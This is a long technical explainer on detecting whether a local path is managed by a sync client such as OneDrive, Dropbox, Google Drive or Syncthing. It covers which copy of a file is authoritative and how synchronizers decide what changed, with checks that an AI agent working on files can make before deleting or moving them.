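# Detecting whether a local path is sync-managed and which copy is authoritative

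## What a sync-managed path is and why to check before changing a file

File synchronization keeps the same files on several devices by automatically copying changes from each device to the others. The program that does this on each device is called a sync client, and OneDrive, Dropbox, Google Drive for desktop and iCloud Drive all use one. The client watches a folder, uploads changes from it to the company's servers (the cloud store) and downloads changes from there. The top folder that a client manages, with everything beneath it, is its sync root. A path (the address of a file or folder on a disk) is sync-managed if a sync client will apply changes made there, including deletions, to other copies.

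Suppose a laptop, a cloud store and a phone all hold report.docx, and someone deletes the file on the laptop. The laptop's sync client compares the folder with its record of the last sync, finds the file missing and treats the absence as a deletion. It sends that deletion to the cloud store, which removes its copy. When the phone next connects, its client removes the phone's copy too, so the file is gone from all three places.

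Before it was deleted, report.docx may have looked like any other file, with a name, a size and a place in a folder, and the delete command succeeded in the normal way. A person may remember setting up the sync client, but an AI agent (here, a language model that can run commands and change files on someone's computer) often starts with only a folder listing, which can look the same whether or not a client is syncing the folder.

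Changes made elsewhere can also affect files on the laptop. Google says that with Drive for desktop, an edit, deletion or move in the cloud also happens on the computer, and vice versa. According to Apple's *Delete files in iCloud Drive on iCloud.com*, deleting a file on the website deletes it from every device that has iCloud Drive turned on.

### Sync, backup and network drives

A sync client makes the copies of a file alike, so it carries over a mistaken deletion just as it does a deliberate one. Many people still think of a synced folder as a backup, and the providers' wording does little to discourage them. In OneDrive, the setting that keeps file content in the cloud until someone opens the file is on a tab named "Sync and back up", according to Microsoft's *Save disk space with OneDrive Files On-Demand for Windows*. The usual definition of a backup is narrower. The *backup* entry in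 the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines it as a "copy of files and programs made to facilitate recovery if necessary." Such a copy is useful because it stays as it was when the original goes wrong.

Google's desktop app can sync a folder with Google Drive or back it up to Google Photos from the same settings window. With syncing, changes on either side appear on the other. Google says that a Photos backup uploads only photos and videos, that deleting one copy leaves the other alone, and that an edited picture uploads as a new image. According to Google's advanced guide, a folder can have both settings at once, and its photos then upload twice. Knowing that Google's app handles a folder is therefore not enough to predict what a deletion will do.

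Sync does not require a cloud store. According to its *FAQ*, Syncthing exchanges files directly between a person's own machines and replicates creation, modification and deletion among them. Because it replicates changes and deletions, its developers advise against relying on it as a backup. A forum answer in *Use syncthing as a backup tool?* quotes them recommending other tools to keep data safe from "your (or our) mistakes".

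In June 2024, a OneDrive user deleted everything in the OneDrive folder to stop constant warnings that the account was out of space. The files disappeared from the PC as well, the user reported on Microsoft's support forum in *Deleting files from onedrive also deleted them from my PC?* (2024). The online recycle bin still had them, but restoring them would have put the account back over its limit. A volunteer replied that the user was confusing storage or backup with sync, and that sync is meant, in part, "to ensure that files are deleted".

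Unlike a synced folder, a network drive gives several computers access to one copy on a server, so there is no second copy to fall out of date. Balasubramaniam and Pierce (1998), in *What is a File Synchronizer?*, made this distinction for the early sync tools that served laptops and handheld organisers. Those tools left the user with replicas, separate copies of the same files that could differ until the next sync, rather than trying to present a "single filesystem". Deleting a file is about as dangerous on a network drive as in a synced folder, because either way it can disappear for everybody.

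In Balasubramaniam and Pierce's 1998 model, users started each sync themselves, so it was reasonable to assume they knew about the replicas. Today's clients run in the background. Marshall and Tang (2012), in *That syncing feeling*, surveyed 106 people and interviewed 19 of them about services such as Dropbox. One interviewee, a podcast producer, said his co-hosts thought of their shared files as being "in the cloud" and did not necessarily understand that the files were also in a folder on their own computers. The participants were a small group of early adopters, so the study can't show how common this confusion is in the wider population. *ExD* (2023), a paper on explaining deletion to users, also cites research in which cloud users were unsure how many copies of their data existed.

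### Managed, on this disk, authoritative

Three questions about a file are easy to confuse: whether a sync client manages its path, whether its content is on this disk, and which copy is authoritative, meaning the one the others should be made to match. Sync management determines how far a change to the file will spread. The content must be on this disk for a program to read the file without a network, or for this machine to supply a copy if the others are lost. Sync management and local content are independent, as four possible states of report.docx on the laptop show.

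| State of report.docx | Does a sync client manage the path? | Is the content on this disk? | Effect of deleting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed and downloaded | Yes | Yes | Removes the file from the laptop, the cloud store and the phone |
| Managed and online-only | Yes | No | Removes the file from the cloud store and the phone, although the laptop had only an entry for it |
| Unmanaged and present | No | Yes | Removes this copy alone, which may be the only one |
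| Unmanaged stub left behind | No | No | Removes a dead entry, or fails; any cloud original stays as it was |

An online-only file appears on the laptop as a placeholder, a local entry that stands for a cloud file. According to Microsoft's documentation for sync client developers, an empty placeholder on Windows takes up about 1 KB and looks like a typical file to other programs.

Some unmanaged files were once managed by a sync client, though most never were. Google Drive can mirror a user's files, keeping a full copy on the computer, or stream them, keeping them mainly in the cloud and showing them on a virtual drive. According to Google's *Stream & mirror files with Drive for desktop*, the old mirrored folder no longer syncs after a user switches from mirroring to streaming. It stays on the disk until the user deletes it, and its name and contents may still make it look like a Google Drive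 folder, but edits there don't reach other devices.

Stubs are harder to recognise. In *Error 0x8007016A* (May 2023), a user who had lost access to a OneDrive account took the files' correct extensions and plausible sizes as evidence that their content was on the PC. Yet every attempt to open, copy or move the files failed. They had been in the middle of syncing, so it is unclear how much of their content was on the disk, but a plausible size in a listing evidently did not guarantee a readable file. In *Error 0x8007016A* (August 2023), another user got the same error from an abandoned sync root. OneDrive had moved to the C: drive about a year before, and the old folder on D: still held duplicates, some of which the user could not delete. The user was also afraid that syncing the old folder again might make files disappear.

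A path is still sync-managed while its client is paused or offline, because the client will sync any changes once it resumes. Marshall and Tang describe Dropbox handling offline edits this way. If a program deletes report.docx while nothing is syncing, the deletion will still reach the other synced copies later.

### Which copy is authoritative

The authoritative copy is the one with the latest intended content. To find it, people ask which version the sync client will copy over the others at the next sync, which version the owner last meant to have, or which version someone could recover after a mistake. The answers can differ.

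Say the owner edits report.docx on the laptop during a flight, while the cloud store has yesterday's version. The latest intended content is on the laptop. If nobody has changed the file elsewhere, the client will upload that version after landing, so the first two tests agree. But if the laptop breaks before the upload, only yesterday's version can be recovered. Google warns that in streaming mode, clearing or corrupting the local cache can destroy changes that have not yet uploaded.

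Now suppose the owner damaged report.docx last week, the damage has synced, and the owner restores a good version from a backup disk. The client may still replace the restored file with the damaged one, even though the restored file is the one the owner wants. Borrill (2026) writes in *Why iCloud Fails* that if iCloud is active during a restore from Time Machine, macOS's built-in backup program, its client may treat the cloud's state as authoritative and overwrite the restored files. Borrill is promoting his own networking design as the remedy, and he gives no figure for how often this happens. His account is a reason to check before restoring into a synced folder, but it doesn't show that restores usually fail.

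If a file is deleted by mistake, the client deletes the other synced copies too. The content may then survive only in a recycle bin, and for a limited time. Microsoft keeps deleted OneDrive items for up to 30 days on personal accounts and up to 93 days on work or school accounts. Apple says iCloud Drive keeps deleted files for 30 days unless someone removes them sooner. Dropbox's *Backup vs. sync* (2025) gives a period of 30 days or more, depending on the plan.

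Dropbox says that with sync, "there is no single source file". Either the cloud copy or the laptop copy can be behind the other, so the cloud copy isn't necessarily the original.

Borrill reports that a 366 GB archive folder diverged from the main iCloud Drive over years of normal use, with 57 folders present in both places but differing in content. The file times were no longer trustworthy, so the clean-up compared the contents of every file. Such a comparison shows which files are identical, but where two versions differ, someone still has to decide which one the owner wanted, and people often guess. When one of Marshall and Tang's interviewees found an extra copy with parentheses in its name, he would look for a noticeable difference and then usually delete that copy. When extra copies filled a whole folder, he checked a few and, in what he called "a leap of faith", deleted the rest.

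### What "delete the local copy" can mean

Someone who asks to delete the local copy of report.docx may want to free disk space and keep the file in the cloud, or may want the file gone entirely. Sync clients have separate commands for freeing space. OneDrive has "Free up space", and Apple's *Work with folders and files in iCloud Drive* describes "Remove Download". These commands remove the content from the disk and keep the cloud copy. An ordinary delete command inside a sync root can also remove the cloud copy. Microsoft states that deleting even an online-only file deletes it from OneDrive "on all devices and online".

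People have long confused freeing up space with deleting files. Marshall and Tang thought this was perhaps the most common misconception about shared synced folders. Collaborators deleted files from their own machines to save space, and the files disappeared for everyone. One interviewee lost a huge folder that only he used after a manager decided to clean up. On Dropbox's forum, newtonprints needed space on one computer and asked whether a folder deleted there would survive in the cloud and on the other machine. Someone replied that it would not, and suggested making the files online-only or using selective sync, which keeps chosen folders off a particular device. In *I don't know how OneDrive works (sync)*, antoniomdv (2023) complained that deletions spread everywhere, and another user, Mike Williams, answered, "You want to free up space, not delete files."

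The wording can also mislead in the other direction. Howell (2026) objected that OneDrive "automatically deletes all local copies" of files after upload, but the feature in question was making them online-only. In *How can deleting a OneDrive online folder …* (2023), a user was confused by a warning that deleting an online-only folder "permanently removes it from your PC", since an online-only folder's files aren't stored there. The answer was that the command would delete the actual files online, which the quoted part of the warning does not mention.

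An agent can't tell what the person means from the phrase alone. If the request comes with a complaint about a full disk, the person probably wants space, and a plain delete would destroy the original they were counting on. The OneDrive user of June 2024 wanted the opposite, to clear the cloud store and keep the files on the PC. In that case, someone has to copy the files outside the sync root before deleting the synced ones.

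### What an agent needs to know before it acts

Before reading a file, the agent needs to know whether its content is on the disk. Microsoft describes how opening a Windows placeholder makes the client download the file, which takes a connection, time and disk space. This hardly matters for one document, but a script that searches every file in a large folder for a phrase could download them all. A file that the agent has already read may also need downloading again, because macOS can remove the content between sessions, a problem that Borrill raises for coding agents in particular. The agent also needs to know whether the local version is current, or it may summarise a report that someone has since rewritten on their phone.

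Before editing a file, the agent also needs to know whether the version on disk is current, since changes on two devices can conflict. It should know who will receive the result as well. Borrill points out that a sync client could upload a file while a program is still writing it. He presents this as a possibility given how the two programs work, so it is a risk to allow for rather than a measured failure.

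The effect of moving a file depends on both the source and destination folders. Moving report.docx between two folders of the same OneDrive account keeps it in OneDrive, but moving it to a folder outside OneDrive downloads it there and removes it from OneDrive. Apple says that dragging an item out of iCloud Drive likewise copies it to the Mac and removes it from iCloud Drive on all of the user's devices. So moving a file from a synced folder to an unsynced one, even on the same disk, can make it unavailable on the user's phone and to colleagues.

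An agent needs to know the most before deleting a file. It has to find out whether a sync client manages the path, whether the person wants the file gone or only wants to free up space, whether any copy has changes that the others lack, and how long a deleted version would remain recoverable. It also needs to know who shares the folder and in what role. According to Apple's *Delete shared files or folders in iCloud Drive on iCloud.com*, an owner who deletes a shared folder on iCloud.com removes it from everyone's devices, while a participant who deletes the folder removes it only from their own. However, a participant with editing rights who deletes a file inside the folder removes that file for everyone.

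Deleting a folder can lose work even if no sync client manages it. When users switch from mirroring to streaming, Google tells them to make sure their files have finished syncing before they delete the old mirrored folder. If some files haven't, that folder, which no longer syncs, holds the only copy of the latest work.

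## How file synchronizers decide what changed, from 1983

When two copies of report.docx differ, a sync client has to work out whether one is merely out of date or people have changed both. A group at the University of California, Los Angeles faced this problem around 1980 while building LOCUS, an operating system that kept copies of a file on several networked machines. When the network split into parts that could not reach each other, people could go on editing in each part. *Detection of Mutual Inconsistency in Distributed Systems* (Parker, Popek and colleagues, 1983) described how to tell, once the parts reconnected, which copies could safely replace others.

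A laptop on a flight is like a LOCUS machine that has lost its network connection. Jayakar (2020) writes in *Rewriting the heart of our sync engine* that such disconnections are abnormal for many distributed systems but "standard operation" for Dropbox.

### Version vectors

Parker and colleagues gave each copy of a file a version vector, a list of how many updates to the file were made on each machine. Their paper seems to have introduced the term, according to *Who invented vector clocks?* (2023). If every number in one copy's vector is at least as large as the matching number in the other's, that copy includes every update the other has and can replace it. If each vector has a larger number in some position, each copy has an update the other lacks, and the copies conflict.

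Suppose the owner creates report.docx on a laptop and syncs it to a phone. Both copies now have the vector ⟨laptop: 1, phone: 0⟩. The owner then edits the file on the phone, which changes the phone's vector to ⟨laptop: 1, phone: 1⟩. Both numbers are at least as large as those in the laptop's vector, so the phone's version descends from the laptop's and can replace it.

Suppose the owner had also edited the file on the laptop before the devices synced again. The laptop's vector is ⟨laptop: 2, phone: 0⟩ and the phone's is ⟨laptop: 1, phone: 1⟩. Each is ahead in one position, so neither version descends from the other. If the owner merges the two versions on the laptop, the software takes the larger number in each position and adds one for the laptop, giving ⟨laptop: 3, phone: 1⟩. The merged version can replace any old copy that turns up later. The design notes for Magic Folder, a more recent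 sync tool, make the same distinction. They call a change from another device an overwrite if that device had your latest version when the change was made. Otherwise they call it a conflict, and only then should the software involve the user.

A simpler scheme would stamp each file with the times of its last two updates. Parker and colleagues rejected it because it raises false alarms: two edits in a row on the phone would look like a conflict even if nobody had edited the laptop's copy. They proved that version vectors conflict only when people have changed copies independently. But the vectors track a file's history, not its content, so identical copies can conflict. If two halves of a broken network each reduce a $20 million bank balance to zero, the balances match but their vectors conflict. Reporting a conflict is correct here because someone may have withdrawn the money twice.

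This works only if every machine's count stays correct. Ramarao (1987), in *Comments on "Detection of Mutual Inconsistency in Distributed Systems"*, argued that keeping the counts correct is impossible if the network can rearrange itself arbitrarily after a break. A client that syncs with a single cloud store needs only the last synced state, which is a record of what both sides held when they last agreed.

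### The three-way comparison

Balasubramaniam and Pierce worked out in 1998 how a synchronizer should use such a record. It first compares each side with the last synced state to find what changed, and then decides what to copy. For a path *p*, let O(*p*) be what was there at the last sync, A(*p*) what the laptop has now and B(*p*) what the cloud has now. Each value can be a file's content, a folder or nothing at all, so creating and deleting a file count as changes too. There are four rules:

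1. If A(*p*) = B(*p*), leave both sides as they are.
2. If the laptop's side has not changed since O, give both sides the cloud's version.
3. If the cloud's side has not changed since O, give both sides the laptop's version.
4. If both sides have changed and A(*p*) ≠ B(*p*), report a conflict and leave both alone.

Balasubramaniam and Pierce proved that these rules allow only one outcome for any pair of folders. *Mysteries of Dropbox* (Hughes, Pierce and colleagues, 2016) reports that Unison, a synchronizer Pierce helped write, also compares two sides at a time and involves the user in settling conflicts. Dropbox's current software makes the same comparison in the background. *Testing sync at Dropbox* (Goldberg, 2020) describes the software's three records as a Remote Tree for the cloud, a Local Tree for the disk and a Synced Tree for the last synced state. Syncing is complete when all three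 match.

The rules give these results for a single file:

| On the laptop since the last sync | In the cloud since the last sync | What the client should do |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Nothing |
| Edited | Unchanged | Upload the laptop's version |
| Unchanged | Edited | Download the cloud's version |
| Edited | Edited, with the same result | Copy nothing and update the record |
| Edited | Edited, with a different result | Treat it as a conflict |
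| Deleted | Unchanged | Delete the cloud copy |
| Unchanged | Deleted | Delete the laptop's copy |
| Deleted | Deleted | Remove the file from the record |
| Deleted | Edited | Treat it as a conflict |
| Edited | Deleted | Treat it as a conflict |
| Newly created | Never there | Upload the file |
| Never there | Newly created | Download the file |

If someone deletes a folder on the laptop while someone else edits one file inside it in the cloud, the whole folder is in conflict. Balasubramaniam and Pierce would leave everything in it unchanged on both sides, including the files nobody edited.

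To detect changes, a client could keep a full copy of every file from the last sync and compare it with the current one, but that takes a lot of disk space and time. Less demanding methods check a file's modification time, its size or a content hash (a short value computed from its bytes). Balasubramaniam and Pierce allow a synchronizer to flag unchanged files as changed, as long as it never misses a real change. Some services don't meet that requirement. The file-transfer service Files.com compares only names and sizes, according to *Determining When To Sync A File*, so changing a 5 to a 6 in a text file could go undetected. Syncthing hashes each block of a file, according to its *Understanding Synchronization* page.

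### When a missing file counts as deleted

Suppose report.docx is in the cloud but not on the laptop. Someone may have deleted it from the laptop or just added it to the cloud. The two folders look the same in both cases, a problem that Balasubramaniam and Pierce call the "insert/delete ambiguity".

If report.docx is in the cloud but not on the laptop, the client checks its record of the last synced state. If the record lists the file, the laptop once had it, so the client infers a deletion and removes the cloud copy. If the record doesn't list it, the file is new in the cloud and the client downloads it. Goldberg gives this as a reason for keeping the Synced Tree, because without it Dropbox could not distinguish a file added in the cloud from one the user had deleted locally.

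A client that loses its record has to infer what changed, and it can be wrong either way. Suppose the owner deletes report.docx on the phone, and the cloud store removes its copy. The laptop is offline and still has the file, but its client loses its record before reconnecting. If the client assumes that a file found on only one side is new, it uploads report.docx and undoes the deletion. If it instead assumes that a missing file was deleted, it makes the worse mistake of deleting from the cloud a file that a colleague has just added and the laptop never had.

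The cautious approach is to treat every file as possibly changed. Files that match need no action, and all other differences become conflicts for someone to review. This can produce many conflicts, but it destroys nothing. To keep deleted files from coming back, LOCUS treated a deletion as an update that left a version of length zero, and kept information about the file until every copy had reached that state. An old copy on a machine that had been disconnected for weeks would then be recognized as out of date.

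A client can also mistake a move for a deletion even when its record is intact. Dropbox's old software treated a move as a deletion from one place and an addition in another. Jayakar writes that if a network fault let the deletion through but not the addition, the file would be missing from the server and the user's other devices. The new software gives each file an identifier that stays the same when the file moves, so a move is a single change.

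### What clients do about conflicts

Balasubramaniam and Pierce could leave conflicts to the person who had started the sync, but a background client usually runs with nobody available to resolve them. When two devices have edited the same file, Dropbox keeps one version under the original name and saves the other next to it as a conflict copy, with a name such as "paper.tex (John's conflicted copy)".

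In Hughes and colleagues' model of this behaviour, the version that reaches the server first keeps the name. So if the owner spends a three-hour flight rewriting report.docx while a colleague corrects one comma online, the colleague's version stays as report.docx and the rewrite becomes the conflict copy. The ordinary name doesn't indicate which version is newer or better, and anyone who deletes the oddly named files to tidy up may delete the best version.

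When one device deletes a file and another edits it, Dropbox keeps the edited file and doesn't make a conflict copy. According to *Data Synchronization* (Csirmaz and Csirmaz, 2022), synchronizers commonly favour creating over deleting because it is easier to delete something again than to recreate it.

Csirmaz and Csirmaz developed a general theory of such choices. They describe every change as a command with three parts: the path, what was there before and what is there afterwards. They set aside the commands that both sides share. Two of the remaining commands, one from each side, conflict if they act on the same path or if one path lies inside the other. To settle a conflict, the synchronizer picks one command to keep and discards every command from the other side that conflicts with it.

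Suppose the owner deletes report.docx on the laptop and then deletes Reports, the folder that held it. Meanwhile, a colleague creates notes.docx in the cloud's copy of Reports. Creating notes.docx conflicts with deleting the folder, because the file can't exist without it, but doesn't conflict with deleting report.docx. If the synchronizer keeps the new file, Reports stays and contains only notes.docx. If it deletes the folder instead, notes.docx is lost too.

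Csirmaz and Csirmaz proved that settling one conflict this way can settle others but never creates a new one, so the process always ends. Before going ahead, a program could also show the user the discarded commands as a list of what each side would lose. The rule works less well when two people have edited the same file, because it keeps one edit and discards the other. Csirmaz and Csirmaz accept that this may not be the best outcome. A conflict copy saves both edits but creates a file that neither person asked for.

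### What testing found in Dropbox, ownCloud and Google Drive

Hughes and colleagues tested whether real services followed rules like these. They installed each sync client on several virtual machines and had a program called QuickCheck generate random sequences of reads, writes and deletions of a single file. After each test they checked whether any order of uploads and downloads could explain the results. If none could, QuickCheck looked for a shorter sequence that still failed.

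Google Drive behaved as expected. Dropbox sometimes restored a deleted file and kept it, even when only one machine was making changes. It could also lose an edit. In one test, one machine created a file, and a second machine overwrote it almost immediately after receiving it. Dropbox never uploaded the new version. If the first machine then changed the file again, that change replaced the second machine's edit without producing a conflict copy.

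The open-source service ownCloud also lost edits. The researchers found in its source code that the client detected changes by looking for a different modification time or length, but recorded times only to the nearest second. If a program wrote to a file twice within a second without changing its length, the client missed the second write. In another case, the researchers deleted hundreds of old test folders and then created new ones. ownCloud deleted the new folders from the machine where they had been created, perhaps because it handled the deletions and creations in the wrong order.

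Dropbox reproduced the problems and said it was working on fixes. It did not believe that they had occurred outside the lab, because data loss required a local edit within the same second as the remote change and a file of the same size. Someone typing in a word processor is unlikely to meet both conditions, but a script that acts on files as soon as they arrive could easily do so.

These results describe software from about 2016, and Dropbox released its rewritten client in 2020. According to Goldberg, the company was by then running tens of millions of random tests on it every night. Some of them looked for a race in which one person's client receives an instruction to delete a shared file, that person saves new work in the file at the same moment, and the client deletes the new work. Hughes and colleagues also found that the clients' status icons were often wrong, because the clients themselves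 did not correctly track whether they had finished syncing.

### Why modification time is a weak judge

Without a record of the last sync, a synchronizer can keep the file with the newest modification time, but this works only if the devices' clocks agree. When both copies had changed, PowerMerge, a Macintosh synchronizer that Balasubramaniam and Pierce tried in 1998, kept the newer one and discarded the other edit. Borrill says iCloud still settles conflicts by modification time.

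Suppose the laptop's clock is ten minutes slow:

| Correct time | What happens | Time on the device's clock |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The owner edits report.docx on the phone, which uploads it | 10:00 |
| 10:02 | The laptop downloads the phone's version | 9:52 |
| 10:05 | The owner corrects a mistake in the file on the laptop | 9:55 |

The correction was made last, but its timestamp is five minutes earlier than the cloud version's, so a client that keeps the version with the newest timestamp restores the mistake.

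Dropbox's password manager had this fault after its release in 2020. In *Fighting the forces of clock skew when syncing password payloads* (2022), Karabinos, Xu and Hannon describe how older login details sometimes replaced newer ones because a device's clock was wrong. They fixed this by keeping a third copy from the last sync. In the example above, the third copy is the version the laptop downloaded at 10:02. The cloud's version still matches it but the laptop's doesn't, so the client uploads the correction without comparing times. The password manager still compares times when both sides have changed the same item, so a wrong clock can still make it keep the older version, though far less often.

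Computer clocks are often wrong. Kaptur (2019), who had worked on Dropbox's desktop client, said in a conference talk that a clock error of ten parts per million adds up to about a second a day, or 30 seconds a month. One Dropbox user's clock jumped back ten minutes between six and ten times an hour, and the leading theory was that the user was cheating at video games.

Modification times can be misleading even when clocks are correct. On Unix systems, renaming a file doesn't change its modification time. If the owner renames last month's draft to report.docx, replacing the current file, the path has new content with an old timestamp.

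### Why two copies are not enough

Suppose report.docx gives a price of £500 on the laptop and £600 in the cloud. If the last synced version had £500, someone changed the price in the cloud and the laptop copy is out of date. If it had £600, someone changed it on the laptop. If it had £550, both copies have changed and there is a conflict. The laptop and cloud copies have the same contents in each of these cases, so comparing them with each other can't show which is authoritative.

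A program therefore needs evidence of what each version replaced. Cloud services supply part of this evidence through revision IDs. *Sync Logic*, from the documentation for the open-source Dropbox client Maestral, explains that when Maestral uploads an edit, it specifies the revision the edit is meant to replace, so Dropbox can detect a change made in the meantime.

Even a perfect record shows only who changed what since the last sync. If the owner pastes the wrong text into report.docx, the client uploads it like any other edit.

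## Ordinary folders with a sync client behind them, from 2008: locations, icons and status commands

Dropbox, which launched in 2008, put complete, ordinary files in an ordinary folder. Its client kept a private record of the last synced state, but the operating system had no marker to distinguish report.docx in the Dropbox folder from any other report.docx. Other programs had to infer that a file was synced from clues such as the folder's location, files the client left on the disk, the icons it drew and the output of its commands. Many clients still work this way, particularly on Linux.

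### Finding the sync root

The quickest check is to look for a familiar name in the path, but this misses some synced folders and flags some folders that no client manages. Dropbox creates a folder called Dropbox in the user's home folder, but people can move it, and someone who connects a personal and a work account gets two folders with longer names, such as "Dropbox (Personal)". A check by name would also flag an old Dropbox folder that someone copied to a spare disk.

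The desktop app records the real location in a small text file, info.json. On Mac and Linux it is in the hidden folder ~/.dropbox, and on Windows it is in a Dropbox folder under %APPDATA% or %LOCALAPPDATA%. Its contents look like this:

```
{"personal": {"path": "/mnt/data/Dropbox", "host": 123456789,
              "is_team": false, "subscription_type": "Basic"}}
```

Here the sync root is /mnt/data/Dropbox. If the user has connected a work account, a "business" entry gives the path of its folder. In *get sync folder path on local machine*, AS1982 asked whether Dropbox's web API could supply the path. A Dropbox moderator said that it couldn't and recommended info.json.

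A computer can have more than one info.json. Gordon (2016), writing on an Apple mailing list, had two Dropboxes, each with its own hidden settings folder, so a program that read only ~/.dropbox would have missed one. Both synced folders were on another drive, and ~/Dropbox was only a symbolic link. The info.json files gave the real locations, so a path beginning with ~/Dropbox would not have matched either of them.

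Dropbox's own client seems to have the same weakness. Stephen B.25, in *dropbox filestatus unwatched for all files in Dropbox directory*, describes a synced folder on a second disk that also appeared in the home folder through a bind mount, a Linux feature that makes one folder appear at two paths. Dropbox's status command listed every file as "unwatched" when run in the home folder, although syncing worked, and listed the same files as "up to date" when run from the path in info.json. Another forum user explained that the client compares the paths as text, without checking whether they lead to the same place.

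A program can avoid this by comparing the folders themselves. On Mac and Linux, every folder has an inode number, which is unique within its filesystem. The program goes up through report.docx's parent folders and compares each one's device and inode numbers with those of the root in info.json. If both numbers match for any folder, the file is inside the root, whichever path led there. Nearly everything inside the root is sync-managed, but Dropbox never syncs its own cache folder, .dropbox.cache.

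### Marker files

Syncthing can sync any folder the user chooses, so its folders have no typical name. By default it creates an entry called .stfolder at the top of each one, and a program can look for this marker in each of a file's parent folders.

Syncthing's developers added the .stfolder marker to protect against a missing disk. If someone unplugs a USB drive that holds a synced folder, its files disappear as if the owner had deleted them, and the client could send those deletions to every other device. A forum post, *Folder markers are now directories (v0.14.38)*, explains that Syncthing therefore looks for the marker first and stops syncing if it isn't there. According to Syncthing, syncing resumes when the marker comes back, and any files still missing then count as deletions.

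Agents should leave .stfolder, Syncthing's marker folder, alone. It is often empty, so clean-up software sometimes removes it, which stops the sync. Recreating it in response to the error "folder marker missing" can be worse, because if the synced files are on an unplugged drive, Syncthing will delete them from the other devices.

Syncthing's marker is weak evidence that a folder is synced, because users can choose another name for it and anyone who copies the whole folder copies the marker too. Syncthing's settings file, config.xml, is more dependable. It lists each folder's path, its marker name and whether the user has paused the folder, and a program can read it while Syncthing is off.

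According to openSUSE's *onedrive*, the June 2026 manual for the open-source OneDrive client for Linux, the client skips folders containing the marker .nosync only if the user has turned on that check. Otherwise these folders sync like any other.

### Stubs and pointer files

odrive, which brings several cloud accounts together in one folder, uses stub files as placeholders, with the extension .cloud for files and .cloudf for folders, so report.docx appears as report.docx.cloud. A stub takes up zero bytes, even if it stands for a 2 TB video, and double-clicking it downloads the real file. Users can move stubs around within one cloud account, but must download the files before moving them out of the odrive folder.

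These extensions are easy to recognise, but a program that doesn't know them can mishandle the files. A search for Word documents would miss report.docx.cloud, and a script that deletes empty files would select it for deletion. A .cloudf stub can stand for a folder with thousands of files, none of which appears in a local listing until someone opens the stub.

Google Docs documents exist only online. In a synced folder, each one appears as a .gdoc file, and spreadsheets and presentations appear as .gsheet and .gslides files. *Google Document Link File*, an entry in the UK National Archives' register of file formats, describes these as text files that contain a link to the document. Downloading a .gdoc file downloads only the link, so even a folder with full local copies of everything else contains no Google Docs text.

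A backup of the folder doesn't contain the text either. In *Files with \*.gsheet or \*.gdoc extensions*, a user of Insync, a third-party Google Drive client, gave steps to show this. The user wrote a document in Google Drive, let it sync and found a local file of a couple of hundred bytes. If someone copies that file to an external disk and deletes the original from Google Drive and its trash, restoring the copy brings back only a link to a document that no longer exists. Comparing content hashes doesn't help, because two .gdoc files can be identical while the document they link to changes.

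Hunter, in *I Use Google Drive as My Primary File System*, ran into .gdoc files while setting up Claude Cowork, an AI agent that works on files in folders the user shares with it. Hunter's solution was to export the document first, for instance to .docx. That gives the agent the actual text to edit, but the export is a separate copy, so changes to it don't reach the online document.

### Status icons

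For users, the most visible sign of syncing was a small picture on the corner of a file's icon, such as Dropbox's green tick. Windows programs draw these with icon overlay handlers, pieces of code that File Explorer loads and runs. Microsoft's *How to Implement Icon Overlay Handlers* explains that Explorer first gets a picture from each handler and adds it to a list. Before showing a file, Explorer passes the file's name to the handler's IsMemberOf function, which returns S_OK to request the picture for that file and S_FALSE otherwise. The tick therefore depends on the client's code working at that moment and is not a property of the file.

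Windows supports only 15 of these icon overlays. Microsoft's *Why is there a limit of 15 shell icon overlays?* (2019) explains that Windows uses four bits to record which overlay to draw, which gives 16 values, and one of them has to mean "no overlay". According to Microsoft's *Registered icon overlay handlers aren't used by Windows Shell*, the system takes four of the 15 slots and OneDrive takes five, which leaves six for all other programs. Windows ignores any handlers beyond the limit.

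An icon can also show only one overlay at a time. ITWriting's *The battle to own Windows Explorer shell overlay icons* gives the example of a folder that belongs to both OneDrive and Tortoise, a version-control tool with its own overlays. Windows 10 moved OneDrive's symbols to a separate Status column, which has room for several. However, a reader of Microsoft's 2019 article pointed out that OneDrive still used overlays if the user had turned Files On-Demand off. In folders that sync with OneDrive or a similar cloud file system, Windows doesn't run other programs' overlay handlers at all.

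A missing tick therefore has several possible causes. The file may not be synced, other programs may have taken the slots, or another overlay may be displayed instead. The client may also have stopped, which Vanderbilt University's *Dropbox icon overlays not appearing correctly?* calls the most likely explanation. In that case, deletions made now will still spread when the client restarts.

Programs have trouble reading the overlay icons. In *Sync status via explorer icon ovelay*, bcDeeWhy wanted a Windows app to check for Dropbox's green tick but found no simple way to identify it. Windows can give a program an overlay's number, but that is only its position in the list of pictures. A Dropbox moderator replied that the company had no API for this kind of status query.

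The newer icons can be out of date too. In *Cloud File API FAQ-2*, henry (2026) described a problem with a sync client under development. After renaming the top folder of a deep directory tree, the client marked it as in sync, and Windows reported success. The programming interface then returned "In-Sync" for the folder, but File Explorer still showed "Sync Pending". A moderator on Microsoft's forum replied that Explorer updates its icons on its own schedule and can lag after a large rename, and that no documented function forces a refresh.

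Of the two, the programming interface gave the current answer. However, the client itself sets the in-sync state, so the query only returned what henry's client had just written and didn't establish that the cloud had the same content.

Icons on Linux have had similar trouble. In *Dropbox indicator not showing correct status*, bjaanes reported that Dropbox's menu on Ubuntu displayed "Connecting" while the status command showed the client downloading 129 files. The bug tracker listed 68 people with the same problem.

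### Dropbox's status commands

A program on Linux can query the Dropbox client directly. These commands are in the January 2026 version of the manual, ManKier's *dropbox*, and the sample results are typical:

| Command | Sample result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `dropbox status` | Up to date | The client has no transfers waiting |
| `dropbox status` | Downloading 129 files (262.8 kB/sec, 23 hr left) | Some local files may be behind the cloud |
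| `dropbox status` | Dropbox isn't running! | The client has stopped, but the folder may still be a sync root |
| `dropbox filestatus report.docx` | report.docx: up to date | The client manages this path and knows of no unsynced change |
| `dropbox filestatus report.docx` | report.docx: unwatched | The client doesn't recognise this path as one it is watching |
| `dropbox running` | No text, return value 1 | The client is running |

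As the last row shows, `dropbox running` returns 1 if the client is running and 0 if it isn't. Linux commands normally return 0 for success, so the commands under `if dropbox running` in a shell script run only when the client is not running.

"Unwatched" is just as easy to misread. It can mean that the file is outside the Dropbox folder, so deleting it affects only this computer. But Stephen B.25 got the same result for synced files reached by another path. The open-source client Maestral has its own filestatus command, which also reports "uploading", "downloading" and "error". While syncing is paused, Maestral reports "unwatched" for every file. An agent that took this to mean "safe to delete" would queue deletions for the cloud.

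Checking the status can also have side effects. In *linux command "dropbox status" attempts to start dropbox when it's already running*, Stephen B.25 ran the status command and got no status, only what looked like another attempt to launch Dropbox.

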